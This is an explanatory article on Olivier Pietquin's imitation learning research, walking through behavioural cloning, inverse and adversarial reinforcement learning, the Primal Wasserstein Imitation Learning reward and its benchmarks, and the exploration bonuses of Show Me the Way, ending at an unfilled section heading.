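# Olivier Pietquin's Work on Imitation Learning: Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning and the Studies Around It

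## Learning from demonstrations, and Pietquin's part in this work

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to behave like a demonstrator from recorded examples. The demonstrator, or expert, may be a person or another trained program. Olivier Pietquin has worked on the subject since at least 2012, and in 2020 and 2021 he co-wrote four papers on it from Google Research's Brain Team. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) presents PWIL, a method that turns the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's into a reward. *Show Me the Way* is about using demonstrations to guide what an agent tries out. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* is about tuning imitation learning methods when nobody can measure success directly, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compares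 design choices within one family of these methods.

Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action (the forces its motors apply) and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

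All of this assumes a usable reward, but Dadashi and colleagues note that a reward can be hard to specify or too sparse to learn from. For example, nobody has a good formula for careful driving. Opening a door is easy to score, with one point when the door is open, but a robotic hand that moves at random may never earn that point and so has nothing to learn from. In both cases, a person can often demonstrate what to do.

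### Three ways to imitate

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as worked examples. The state is the question, the expert's action is the answer, and an ordinary supervised learner fits one to the other, with no reward and no further contact with the environment. The trouble starts with the clone's first mistake. A wrong action can carry it to a state that the expert seldom or never visited, where it has no examples to go by, so it errs more often and drifts further off. In 2013 Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose the clone picks a different action from the expert's on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and no reward is larger in size than R. Then the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

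2εR / (1 − γ)²

where γ, the discount factor, is a number just under 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task, so the possible loss grows with the square of that length. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the length is 100 steps, and an error rate of one in a hundred already allows a loss of 200R. No two policies can differ by more than that, so at this point the bound guarantees nothing, though a real clone may do far better than the worst case.

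Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert is pursuing an unknown reward. The learner looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on it. The demonstrations never determine the reward uniquely, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. According to *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), early methods had to train a reinforcement learning agent to convergence every time they revised the reward, which took too much computation to be practical in large environments.

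In their 2013 paper, Piot and colleagues asked whether it is worth estimating a reward first instead of cloning the expert directly, and they reached two different answers. In theory, cloning looked better. They compared their bound for cloning with one for SCIRL, an inverse reinforcement learning method that Klein, Geist, Piot and Pietquin had published the year before. SCIRL's bound had a similar term plus an additional one for errors in estimating the expert's long-run behaviour, so on this analysis, estimating a reward only adds error. The comparison is loose, though, because both bounds describe the worst case, and SCIRL's limits the loss under the learned reward, while the one for cloning limits it under the true reward.

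Their experiments partly contradicted this. They generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions each, computed an expert policy for every problem, and gave the learners a single recorded run of between 50 and 500 steps. When every pair of state and action had its own random reward, cloning beat the two inverse methods as the recordings grew longer. The inverse methods did better when the reward depended only on the state, or when it was sparse, meaning non-zero on at most a fiftieth of the pairs. Piot and colleagues think planning explains the difference, though they had no proof. When rewards are everywhere, a wrong action does little harm because the next state offers something similar. When rewards are few, the agent has to act now for a reward much later, and cloning doesn't take later rewards into account.

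The advantage was clearest when they changed the problem after the demonstrations, keeping the same possible moves but altering their probabilities. Under sparse or state-only rewards, and given enough data, an agent that optimised the learned reward in the changed problem did better than the expert's old policy carried over unchanged, which is the best a clone could have learned. A limitation of the whole study is that the agents optimised their learned rewards with complete knowledge of how each problem worked, which a robot does not have.

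Adversarial imitation learning removes the slow inner loop by training the reward and the policy side by side. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced its best-known form, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state s and an action a and estimates the probability p(s, a) that the pair came from the expert. The agent runs its current policy for a while. The discriminator takes some learning steps on the agent's new pairs and the expert's recorded ones, and then the agent takes some learning steps of its own, with a reward that is high wherever the discriminator mistook its behaviour for the expert's. Then the cycle begins again. Leaving aside a term that rewards randomness in the policy, the discriminator tries to raise, and the agent to lower, the quantity

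average over expert pairs of log p(s, a) + average over agent pairs of log(1 − p(s, a)).

Once even a good discriminator can do no better than toss a coin, the two sets of behaviour look alike.

GAIL needs many steps in the environment because its learning rule can use only data from the current policy. In 2019 Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this with Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Dadashi and colleagues later compared with PWIL. DAC stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. It also corrects a bias in the reward. If the discriminator's reward is always positive, an agent does better by prolonging the episode, and if it is always negative, by ending the episode early, regardless of what the expert did. DAC adds an explicit state for the end of the episode and uses the discriminator to learn a reward for it.

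The policy and the discriminator learn against each other. Each improvement in the discriminator changes the policy's reward, and each change in the policy gives the discriminator new behaviour to tell apart from the expert's. Dadashi and colleagues list the practical consequences as unstable training, sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and a need for a lot of data, though they grant that DAC can be data-efficient if someone tunes its discriminator carefully. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* similarly criticises adversarial methods for making the implementation and the learning dynamics much more complicated. Both papers were proposing a replacement for these methods, so their criticisms call for some caution.

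Researchers still use both ways of learning a reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had language models write the reward as program code from an expert's recorded behaviour, so that a person can read and check it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a discriminator to train language models. The discriminator learns to use a small set of features to tell human-approved demonstrations from the model's own answers, and what it learns serves as the reward for further training.

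### Imitation as matching two distributions

A discriminator responds to how often the agent and the expert each produce a given state-action pair, regardless of the step at which it occurs. Dadashi and colleagues start from that comparison. They give each state-action pair in an episode of T steps a weight of 1/T, which yields the agent's state-action distribution. A weight of 1/D on each of the D pairs in the demonstrations yields the expert's. Imitation then means bringing the agent's distribution as close as possible to the expert's. If the two coincide, the agent earns the same average reward per step as the expert under any reward function, because that average is the sum of each pair's reward times its weight.

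How close two distributions are depends on the yardstick. GAIL's game amounts to minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which registers how much weight the two place on the same points and ignores how far apart the other points lie. The Wasserstein distance does take that into account. Picture the agent's pairs as T piles of earth, each of mass 1/T, and the expert's as D holes, each with room for 1/D. A coupling θ is a plan for filling the holes, and θ[i, j] is the mass that goes from pile i to hole j. All the earth has to go somewhere and every hole has to end up exactly full, so the amounts leaving each pile add up to 1/T and the amounts entering each hole to 1/D. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

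W₁ = min over θ of Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) · θ[i, j]

Here xᵢ is the agent's i-th pair, yⱼ is the expert's j-th pair, and d measures how far apart two pairs are. The subscript 1 means that the distances are not squared or raised to any other power.

Suppose states lie on a line and there are no actions. The agent visits the points 0 and 3 equally often, and the expert visits 1 and 5 equally often. Moving 0 to 1 and 3 to 5 gives an average distance of ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5, while moving 0 to 5 and 3 to 1 gives 3.5. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller value, 1.5. If the agent improves and visits 0.9 and 4.9, the Wasserstein distance drops to 0.1, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum because the agent and expert still have no point in common.

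Searching for the plan that moves the points the least is the primal form of W₁. The dual form gives the same number without a plan. It uses a function f that scores each point, with the condition that the scores of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. The largest amount by which the expert's average score can exceed the agent's under any such function equals W₁. In the first version of the example, f(x) = x achieves this maximum, since the expert's average is 3 and the agent's is 1.5, which again gives a gap of 1.5. The dual form also implies that if the task's true reward meets the same condition, the agent's average reward per step can be at most W₁ below the expert's.

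The function f does the job of a discriminator, so the dual form suits adversarial methods. In 2017, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues found that it made training more stable for generative adversarial networks, the image-making systems whose two-player game GAIL had borrowed. Several imitation methods then adopted it. Dadashi and colleagues object that the dual form keeps the two-player game, and that programmers can impose the condition on f only approximately, for instance by clipping the network's weights. The primal form needs no second network, but its optimal plan depends on where all the piles are, which isn't known until the episode is over. PWIL instead uses a greedy coupling, a plan that is easier to compute and is built step by step. PWIL also needs a sensible d, and Dadashi and colleagues admit that defining one is not trivial.

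Two sets of simulated tasks recur in this research. In the Gym locomotion tasks, a body such as the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant or the two-legged Humanoid must move forward without falling. In the Adroit tasks, a robotic hand must turn a pen, open a door, hammer in a nail or move a ball.

### Pietquin before and after 2020

According to *Olivier Pietquin*, an undated biography from Earth Species Project, Pietquin took his doctorate in Mons, Belgium, became a professor of signal processing and machine learning in France, joined DeepMind in 2016 and was later Google Brain's first hire in France. He has since left Google. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on models that interpret animal sounds, lists him and Matthieu Geist under Earth Species Project, an organisation that applies machine learning to animal communication.

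Some of his earlier work on rewards concerned spoken dialogue systems, programs that converse with a user, where it is hard to decide how to score a conversation. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin had experts rate whole dialogues, then distributed the ratings over the states a system can pass through. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, Pietquin (2013) objected that the designer usually handcrafts the reward and thereby "introduces again some expertise in the system". He proposed learning the reward from expert humans instead.

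Pietquin worked with Geist, Bilal Piot and Edouard Klein to find inverse methods that avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly. SCIRL, from 2012, is one example. The user chooses some features of states and actions and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method estimates how much of each feature the expert collects after each action, then trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions from those estimates. The classifier's weights are the weights of the reward. A cascaded method that Klein and colleagues published in 2013 appears again in *Show Me the Way*.

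By 2018 Pietquin was also working on problems where the reward exists but is hard to reach. He is third author, after Todd Hester and Matej Vecerik, of *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, whose agent learns from both the task's reward and an expert's recordings. This is not strictly imitation, since the agent receives the true reward, but it is closely linked to the earlier work. One part of the training objective requires the expert's action to score higher than every other action by a set margin, and Piot and colleagues had used a criterion of the same form to train their clone in 2013.

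Pietquin returned to exploration in October 2020 in a conference tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. He argued that many tasks stay out of reach of deep reinforcement learning "even given almost unlimited compute power and simulation time". He said these tasks are often hard to explore, and that demonstrations can help even when they are not very good. The two reasons he gave for learning from demonstrations, seven years apart, are the same ones Dadashi and colleagues give, that rewards can be hard to write or hard to find.

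The author lists give only limited evidence of how much of the four papers is Pietquin's work. Robert Dadashi is first author of the PWIL paper, Léonard Hussenot of *Show Me the Way* and the hyperparameter study, and Manu Orsini of *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* Pietquin is listed last on the PWIL paper, after Dadashi, Hussenot and Geist. In machine learning the last place often goes to a senior researcher who supervised the project, and his earlier papers suggest that he had this role. But this is only a custom, and an author list does not record who had the idea, ran the experiments or would defend a particular sentence.

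## Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning: a reward from the distance to demonstrations

PWIL rewards the agent at every step. The reward is high when the agent's latest state-action pair is close to an expert pair that earlier steps haven't used up. The matching with the smallest total distance between agent and expert pairs isn't known until the episode is over, so Dadashi and colleagues use a greedy matching, which may have a larger total distance but can be computed at each step.

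### Filling the holes as the steps arrive

Each episode starts with one empty hole for each expert pair. Every step of the agent adds a pile of earth with mass 1/T, and the algorithm moves as much of it as will fit into the nearest hole with room left. It moves any remaining earth to the next nearest hole with room, and so on until the pile is gone. The cost c of the step is the mass moved into each hole times the distance to that hole, summed over the holes used.

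How the agent's steps are matched to expert state-action pairs depends on the amount of data. A full episode of Hopper or Humanoid lasts 1,000 steps. A demonstration of that length, thinned to every twentieth step, has 50 pairs, so each pair can match 20 of the agent's steps. If the agent takes exactly as many steps as there are expert pairs, each step uses up the nearest remaining pair.

Suppose states lie on a line and there are no actions. The expert visited 0, 4 and 9, and the agent visits 0, 5 and 3, in that order.

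| Agent's state | Greedy plan | Cheapest plan | Nearest expert state, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to 0, distance 0 | to 0, distance 0 | to 0, distance 0 |
| 5 | to 4, distance 1 | to 9, distance 4 | to 4, distance 1 |
| 3 | to 9, distance 6 | to 4, distance 1 | to 4, distance 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Every pile has a mass of 1/3, so the costs are these totals divided by 3. The greedy plan goes wrong at the second step, when it sends 5 to 4. That is the best choice at that moment, but it leaves only 9 for when the agent reaches 3. Still, the greedy plan moves all the earth and overfills no hole, so it is one of the plans that the Wasserstein distance takes the minimum over. Its cost is therefore an upper bound on that distance, provided the episode runs its full length.

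The last column shows why the algorithm removes full holes. Without that step, the total is only 2, even though the agent never went near 9. With it, the hole at 9 stays open until some part of the agent's behaviour fills it, and the total grows the longer an agent lingers around 4.

The greedy total depends on the order of the agent's steps. If the agent had visited 0, 3 and 5 in that order, the greedy total would have been 5, the same as the optimum. The order of the expert's steps does not matter, because the algorithm treats the demonstrations as an unordered collection.

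### From cost to reward

The costs depend on the distance d between two state-action pairs. For the locomotion tasks, Dadashi and colleagues use the standardised Euclidean distance. They take the difference between agent and expert in each value that describes the state and action (joint angles, speeds, motor forces), divide it by that value's standard deviation in the demonstrations, and take the square root of the sum of the squares. Without the division, a speed that ranges over ten units would outweigh an angle that ranges over a tenth of one. The division also means that if the expert hardly varies a value, even a small difference in it adds a lot to the distance.

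The reward for a step with cost c is

r = α · exp(−β T c / √(|S| + |A|))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of values in a state and an action. The factor T cancels the 1/T in the mass, and the square root allows for the way distances grow with the number of values. Dadashi and colleagues could thus keep α = β = 5 on all six locomotion tasks. A perfect match earns 5. A step that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation in every value earns about 3, and one that is off by a full standard deviation earns 0.03.

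Because of the exponential, a higher total reward doesn't always mean a lower total cost. Two steps that are each one standard deviation off in every value earn about 0.07 together, while one perfect step and one that is three standard deviations off earn 5, even though the second pair is further from the expert overall. The upper bound is a good motivation for the reward, but experiments have to test whether agents trained on it approach the expert's distribution.

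### A fixed rule and a changing reward

The demonstrations and the two constants fix the rule for computing the reward before training starts. In that sense the reward is derived "offline", as Dadashi and colleagues describe it, and the reward function "does not change", as Dadashi and Hussenot (2020) wrote in *Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime*, a blog post about the method. The reward for a given state and action does change, because it depends on what the agent did earlier in the same episode, and Dadashi and colleagues therefore call the reward non-stationary in the paper. In the example, the agent's last step earns almost nothing even though 3 is close to the expert's 4, because the step before had already used up the 4.

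The reward depends on earlier steps in the episode, which is awkward for a policy that sees only the current state. D4PG, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the main experiments, trains a policy together with a critic that predicts future reward from a state and an action. Neither network receives information about which demonstration steps are still available for matching, so the critic can at best learn an average over the histories that lead to a state. D4PG also learns from stored steps, each of which keeps the reward computed in its original episode, possibly under a much older policy.

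The reward's dependence on history probably matters little for running, since a steady gait keeps returning to the same states and uses up the demonstrated ones evenly. It would matter more in a task such as stirring a pot exactly three times, where the right action depends on what the agent has already done, which the current state may not show. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence as PWIL's tradeoff for avoiding adversarial training.

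### Six simulated bodies

The main experiments used six tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and Reacher, a jointed arm that must touch a target. The expert was a D4PG agent trained on each task's true reward. The imitators received 1, 4 or 11 of its demonstrations, with only one step in every 20 kept except on Reacher, where an episode has only 50 steps. Each method trained for a million environment steps, or 2.5 million on Humanoid, and Dadashi and colleagues repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

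They thinned the demonstrations so that behavioural cloning would drift away from the expert and fall short. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, did the same in their own experiments but saw little practical justification for it, since nobody with a full recording would throw away 95% of it. The more informative comparison is with DAC, the adversarial method:

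| Task | Higher final return | Faster learning | Smaller Wasserstein distance to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PWIL | similar | PWIL |
| Walker2d | similar | similar | PWIL |
| HalfCheetah | PWIL | DAC | similar |
| Ant | PWIL | DAC | PWIL |
| Humanoid | PWIL | DAC performed poorly throughout | PWIL |
| Reacher | DAC | DAC | DAC |

For the last column, Dadashi and colleagues computed the exact Wasserstein distance after each test episode, using agents trained on 11 demonstrations. PWIL has an advantage here because its reward comes from a bound on that distance. But the distance fell during training and the greedy bound stayed close to it, so the reward works as intended on these tasks despite the exponential.

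DAC's faster learning on three tasks is hard to reconcile with the complaint that adversarial methods need too much data. Dadashi and colleagues reply that every run used to tune DAC requires more steps in the environment. That is a fair point, but PWIL's tuning runs should count too.

With a single thinned demonstration, PWIL scored above 7,000 on average on Humanoid, a score at which the agent runs. Other researchers had counted the task as solved at 5,000, which an agent can reach by standing still. PWIL's reward is never negative, so agents gain by staying upright for longer, but that bias alone wouldn't make them run. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) had already reported learning from one demonstration on other robotic tasks, using the dual form and a discriminator. Dadashi and colleagues claim to be the first to consistently get Humanoid to run from one demonstration.

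DAC's original paper had not included Humanoid, and the settings its developers supplied did badly there. Dadashi and colleagues then tried three values for each of six settings, with 11 demonstrations. Of the 729 combinations, 7 averaged above 1,000. This is strong evidence that DAC is fragile on this task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because DAC ran on the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 and PWIL on D4PG. When Dadashi and colleagues combined PWIL's reward with TD3 or a third algorithm, SAC, they reported expert-like results on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher and mixed ones on Walker2d. They made no such claim for Humanoid, so their best result may be partly due to D4PG.

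Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared adversarial imitation with several alternatives, giving every method the same tuning budget. They didn't test PWIL, but the best of the newer methods on their four simulated bodies was GMMIL, which, like PWIL, rewards closeness to expert pairs and has no discriminator. They recommended trying non-adversarial methods first, though the support for this comes largely from GMMIL. Two other non-adversarial methods did no better overall than the adversarial ones, and plain cloning beat GMMIL on two of the four bodies.

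### Removing one part at a time

Dadashi and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of PWIL, and changing the distance had the largest effect. When they used the ordinary Euclidean distance, without dividing by the standard deviations, performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper. Part of this drop may come from scale, because they kept β at 5 while the distances it multiplies changed size. Even so, PWIL requires someone to choose a distance in advance, and a poor choice can greatly reduce performance.

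In another version, expert pairs were never removed after being matched, so the agent's reward always depended on the nearest expert pair, as in the last column of the example. Performance fell significantly on three of the six tasks (Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), which is too few to support the paper's claim that the removal step is "*sine qua non*" for recovering expert behaviour.

The third change removed the expert data that PWIL normally puts in D4PG's store of past experience before training. This data consists of 50,000 expert pairs, all marked with the maximum reward of 5. With one thinned demonstration, PWIL copies each pair about a thousand times to reach that number. Results were worse without this data, significantly so on Walker2d and Ant. Some of PWIL's success therefore comes from giving the learner expert data directly, which is separate from optimal transport.

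The last version matched only the expert's states, not the actions. It still learned what Dadashi and colleagues call non-trivial behaviour on all six tasks. This matters for learning from video, where the expert's actions are not recorded.

### How many settings?

Dadashi and colleagues write that PWIL's reward relies on only two hyperparameters, α and β. They tried 1, 5 and 10 for each. Training an agent on that reward also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm, which has its own settings. For D4PG, they searched over 192 combinations of four settings: its two learning rates, the amount of random noise in its actions and how often it updates. With TD3, they had to vary the number of expert pairs in the replay buffer from task to task, using 1,000 on Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d and none on the other three.

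The claim of "two hyperparameters" is reasonable as a comparison of rewards. DAC also has the settings of its own reinforcement learning algorithm, and its discriminator adds an architecture, a learning rate and a regulariser. But the claim leaves out most of the work of getting PWIL to run, including choosing the distance.

### Opening a door from images

In the final experiment, the program also had to learn the distance measure. A simulated robotic hand had to open a door whose position changed in every episode. People recorded 25 demonstrations in virtual reality, and PWIL received only the images, without actions or joint positions. Temporal cycle-consistency learning trained a network to turn each image into 32 numbers by aligning the videos, so that images from the same stage of the task got similar numbers. The distance between two images was the Euclidean distance between their sets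 of numbers.

With β lowered to 1 and SAC as the learning algorithm, the agents consistently opened the door within 1.5 million steps, across 10 seeds. Episodes ended as soon as the door opened, which removed any incentive to prolong them. Dadashi and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They did not run DAC on this task, and they had to search for settings for the image network. Still, the result shows that a distance learned from a couple of dozen videos can be good enough for PWIL.

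### Later rewards from optimal transport

Much of the later work drops the greedy plan. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, so each episode is already complete and a program can compute a near-optimal plan for it. As Zhu and colleagues describe, Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR, 2023) does this, comparing only states and, like PWIL, passing the costs through an exponential. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) also uses an approximately optimal plan for each episode, but its agent is still gathering experience.

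Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked how much of the optimal transport computation is necessary. They compared OTR with a reward based only on the distance to the nearest expert state, which is close to the version of PWIL that lets the agent match the same expert data repeatedly. OTR's transport plan did not improve the average score on nine offline locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level. The simple reward averaged 75 and OTR 74, against 79 for an agent trained on the true reward. With a stronger learning algorithm, both averaged 84, against 88 for the true reward.

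The results were very different when the agent had to gather its own experience, as in PWIL's experiments. On nine simulated robot-arm tasks, the nearest-state reward never produced a success, while OTR's reward succeeded 44% of the time on average. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to missing time order, since an agent can collect reward by staying near the expert's starting position, but OTR ignores time order too. OTR differs from the nearest-state reward in that its plan has to use every expert state, which probably accounts for most of the gap. This comparison supports PWIL's removal step better than the original ablation did.

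Time order helps somewhat. TemporalOT (2024) compares short stretches of behaviour instead of single moments, and matches two moments only if they occur at similar times. It reached 50% on the same tasks. A much simpler rule that compares each of the agent's steps with the expert's step at the same time reached 46%, or 49% with smoothing. Both assume that the agent moves at roughly the expert's speed. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) addresses demonstrations where this assumption fails. It argues that a cost between single moments can't capture a task whose true reward depends on the whole trajectory. According to Dong and colleagues, its method, ORCA, instead rewards an agent for covering the demonstrated states in the right order.

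In robotics, *ARMADA* (2025) uses the same calculation to match a robot's behaviour to demonstrations, but it uses the result to detect when the robot is failing rather than as a reward.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used PWIL as a baseline. Their own method, LWAIL, is adversarial and uses the dual form, but it measures distances in a space that a network has learned from 10,000 random state pairs. In that space two states are close if an agent can easily get from one to the other. In a maze, for instance, two points on either side of a wall are near each other on the map and far apart for anyone who has to walk. Each method received one demonstration and took a million steps, with five seeds. The scores again put expert level at about 100:

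| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWIL | 78.9 | 20.8 | 84.0 | 105.6 | 72.3 |
| DAC, states only | 109.5 | 61.5 | 45.3 | 113.4 | 82.4 |
| LWAIL, ordinary distance | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| LWAIL, learned distance | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |

PWIL beat LWAIL on Ant but lost to DAC on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. On those same three bodies, Dadashi and colleagues had found PWIL ahead in final return. PWIL's scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 points on Hopper and 33 on HalfCheetah. The demonstrations were different, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method well. Still, a method that needs little tuning should do better than this when other researchers run it.

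The bottom two rows support PWIL's ablation finding that the choice of distance matters. The learned distance raised LWAIL's average by 25 points, with nearly all of the gain on Walker2d and Ant. PWIL can in principle use any distance, whereas dual methods are in practice tied to the Euclidean one. For this reason, Yan, Schwing and Wang chose the primal form in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* and combined it with a learned distance for offline data. A learned distance doesn't help every method, though. When Yang and colleagues added theirs to WDAIL, an earlier adversarial method, its average fell from 90 to 53.

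## Show Me the Way: learning what to explore from demonstrations

In PWIL, the demonstrator already knew how to do the task, and the agent never saw the task's reward. In *Show me the Way* (Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues, 2020), the demonstrator is still looking for the solution, and the agent does receive the task's reward. The agent uses the demonstrations to learn how to explore.

### Paying for novelty

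Random actions seldom lead an agent to a rare reward. A common remedy is an exploration bonus, which is added to the task's own reward, and most bonuses reward novelty. A count-based bonus equals 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The bonus is 1 for the first try, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.

Plain counting stops working when the agent sees camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar an observation is. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent encounters, and its error is the bonus. The error shrinks on observations similar to those it has trained on and stays large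 on unfamiliar ones.

Both bonuses push the agent to try everything. Hussenot and colleagues object that most realistic environments are too large to explore fully and that most of what an agent could try is irrelevant. They cite a 2020 study by Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues in which novelty bonuses lowered performance in most Atari games.

Novelty can also distract an agent in a tiny world. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, 2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. The agent's first action either reveals whether the alarm will ring or permanently switches on a display of random digits and colours. They prove that an agent maximising a particular count-based bonus over 64 or more steps always chooses the display, from which it learns nothing.

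### A reward with a hidden part

Someone with a bunch of keys and a row of locked doors doesn't try the same key in the same door twice. The next move depends on what they have already tried, and their current position doesn't show that. Hussenot and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator's choices depend on the history h, meaning all states and actions so far. They assume that the demonstrator maximises the discounted sum of

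R(s, a) + B(h, a)

where R is the task's known reward and B is an unknown bonus. Recovering B is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already given.

Hussenot and colleagues reject cloning the demonstrator's choices, though it would be simpler, because clones drift away from the demonstrations. They expect this drift to be worse when choices depend on a long history. They also want an approach that carries over to new environments and perhaps new tasks.

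The assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally for some bonus is hard to disprove, because any fixed rule for choosing actions from histories is optimal for some bonus, such as a large one for obeying the rule. A bonus that fits the data is therefore poor evidence that the demonstrator was curious or careful. The model also doesn't represent ignorance separately. A person tries the wrong keys because they don't know which one is right, but in the model they do it because trying those keys earns a bonus. However, one can test whether the learned bonus is useful in a new setting.

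### From predicted actions to a bonus

The method comes from Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. It builds on a similarity between classification and reinforcement learning that the same group describes in *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*. A classifier trained to predict an expert's actions scores each action and picks the highest, just as a reinforcement learning agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is the discounted reward it expects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. If the scores are treated as Q-values, the reward is whatever makes them consistent from one step to the next.

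In *Show me the Way*, the classifier is an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of a sequence. It reads the images so far and outputs one number, or logit, for each possible action. After training, the program computes a target for every recorded step:

B target = Q(h, a) − γ Q(h′, a′) − R(s, a)

Here Q stands for the logits, h′ is the history one step later, and a′ is the action with the highest logit given h′. Suppose Q(h, a) is 2, the next value Q(h′, a′) is 3, γ is 0.99, and the demonstrator received a reward of −1 for the step. The target is then 2 − 2.97 + 1 = 0.03. If the next value were 2, the target would be 1.02, because the task reward and the discounted next value would account for less of Q(h, a). A second LSTM learns to predict these targets from the history and the action. None of these steps requires interacting with the environment.

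The recordings contain only actions the demonstrator took, so they don't prevent the second network from giving other actions a high bonus. At each step, Hussenot and colleagues therefore pick one of the other actions at random and train its bonus towards a low value, B_min. They suggest the smallest target in the data as one possible value for B_min. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), used a value one unit below the minimum and applied this to the whole reward. The difference could matter if waiting has a reward of 0 and moving has a reward of -1. With the smallest target as B_min, waiting then gives a higher immediate total of reward and bonus than any demonstrated move whose bonus is less than 1 above that minimum.

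Hussenot and colleagues bound how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the task reward plus the learned bonus. The gap between the demonstrator's expected return and the best possible return is at most proportional to the two networks' combined error times the task's effective length, 1/(1 − γ). A total reward of zero everywhere would satisfy this bound trivially, but they point out that an accurate classifier has to score the demonstrator's action above the others, which makes a zero reward unlikely.

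The bound concerns the demonstrator and doesn't guarantee how well an agent will learn from the bonus. According to Klein, it also doesn't cover the low value for untaken actions. Klein tested that shortcut on a car that must climb out of a valley and on a highway driving simulator. The cascaded method did at least as well as SCIRL and beat a rival method that also received a much larger set of random recordings. Those experiments support the shortcut for rewards that depend on the current state, but they didn't involve histories.

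### What the logits leave open

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding the same number c(h) to every logit at history h changes no prediction, so training gives no reason to prefer one c to another. The choice can depend on accidents such as the network's initial weights. But the target becomes

old target + c(h) − γ c(h′)

The 0.03 in the example becomes 0.13 if c is 10 everywhere, and 10.03 if c is 10 now and 0 at the next step.

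An extra reward of this form is known as potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only

c(h₀) − γᵀ c(h_T)

Two behaviours with the same start can differ only through the last term, which fades as episodes get longer.

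The bonuses at single steps, however, do depend on c. Suppose c is 10 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. This subtracts 9.9 from the bonus for picking up a key, adds 0.1 to the bonus for each further step holding it, and adds 10 to the bonus for dropping it. The classifier still predicts exactly the same actions, but a chart of the bonus at each step would look very different.

B_min also weakens the guarantee for whole policies. The guarantee requires the shaping term to apply to every action, but here only the targets for the demonstrator's actions include it, and all other actions are trained towards a single constant. Two equally good classifiers can therefore produce bonuses with different optimal policies.

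*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) revisits the two-step approach for demonstrators who choose with some randomness. It proves that any reward consistent with their behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies. Interpreting the reward itself, or using it where actions have different effects, requires an extra rule, such as fixing its average over the actions in each state. By this reasoning, *Show me the Way* could have compared discounted totals from a common start more safely than the bonus at each step. More varied data could also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains why combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity.

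### Keys and doors

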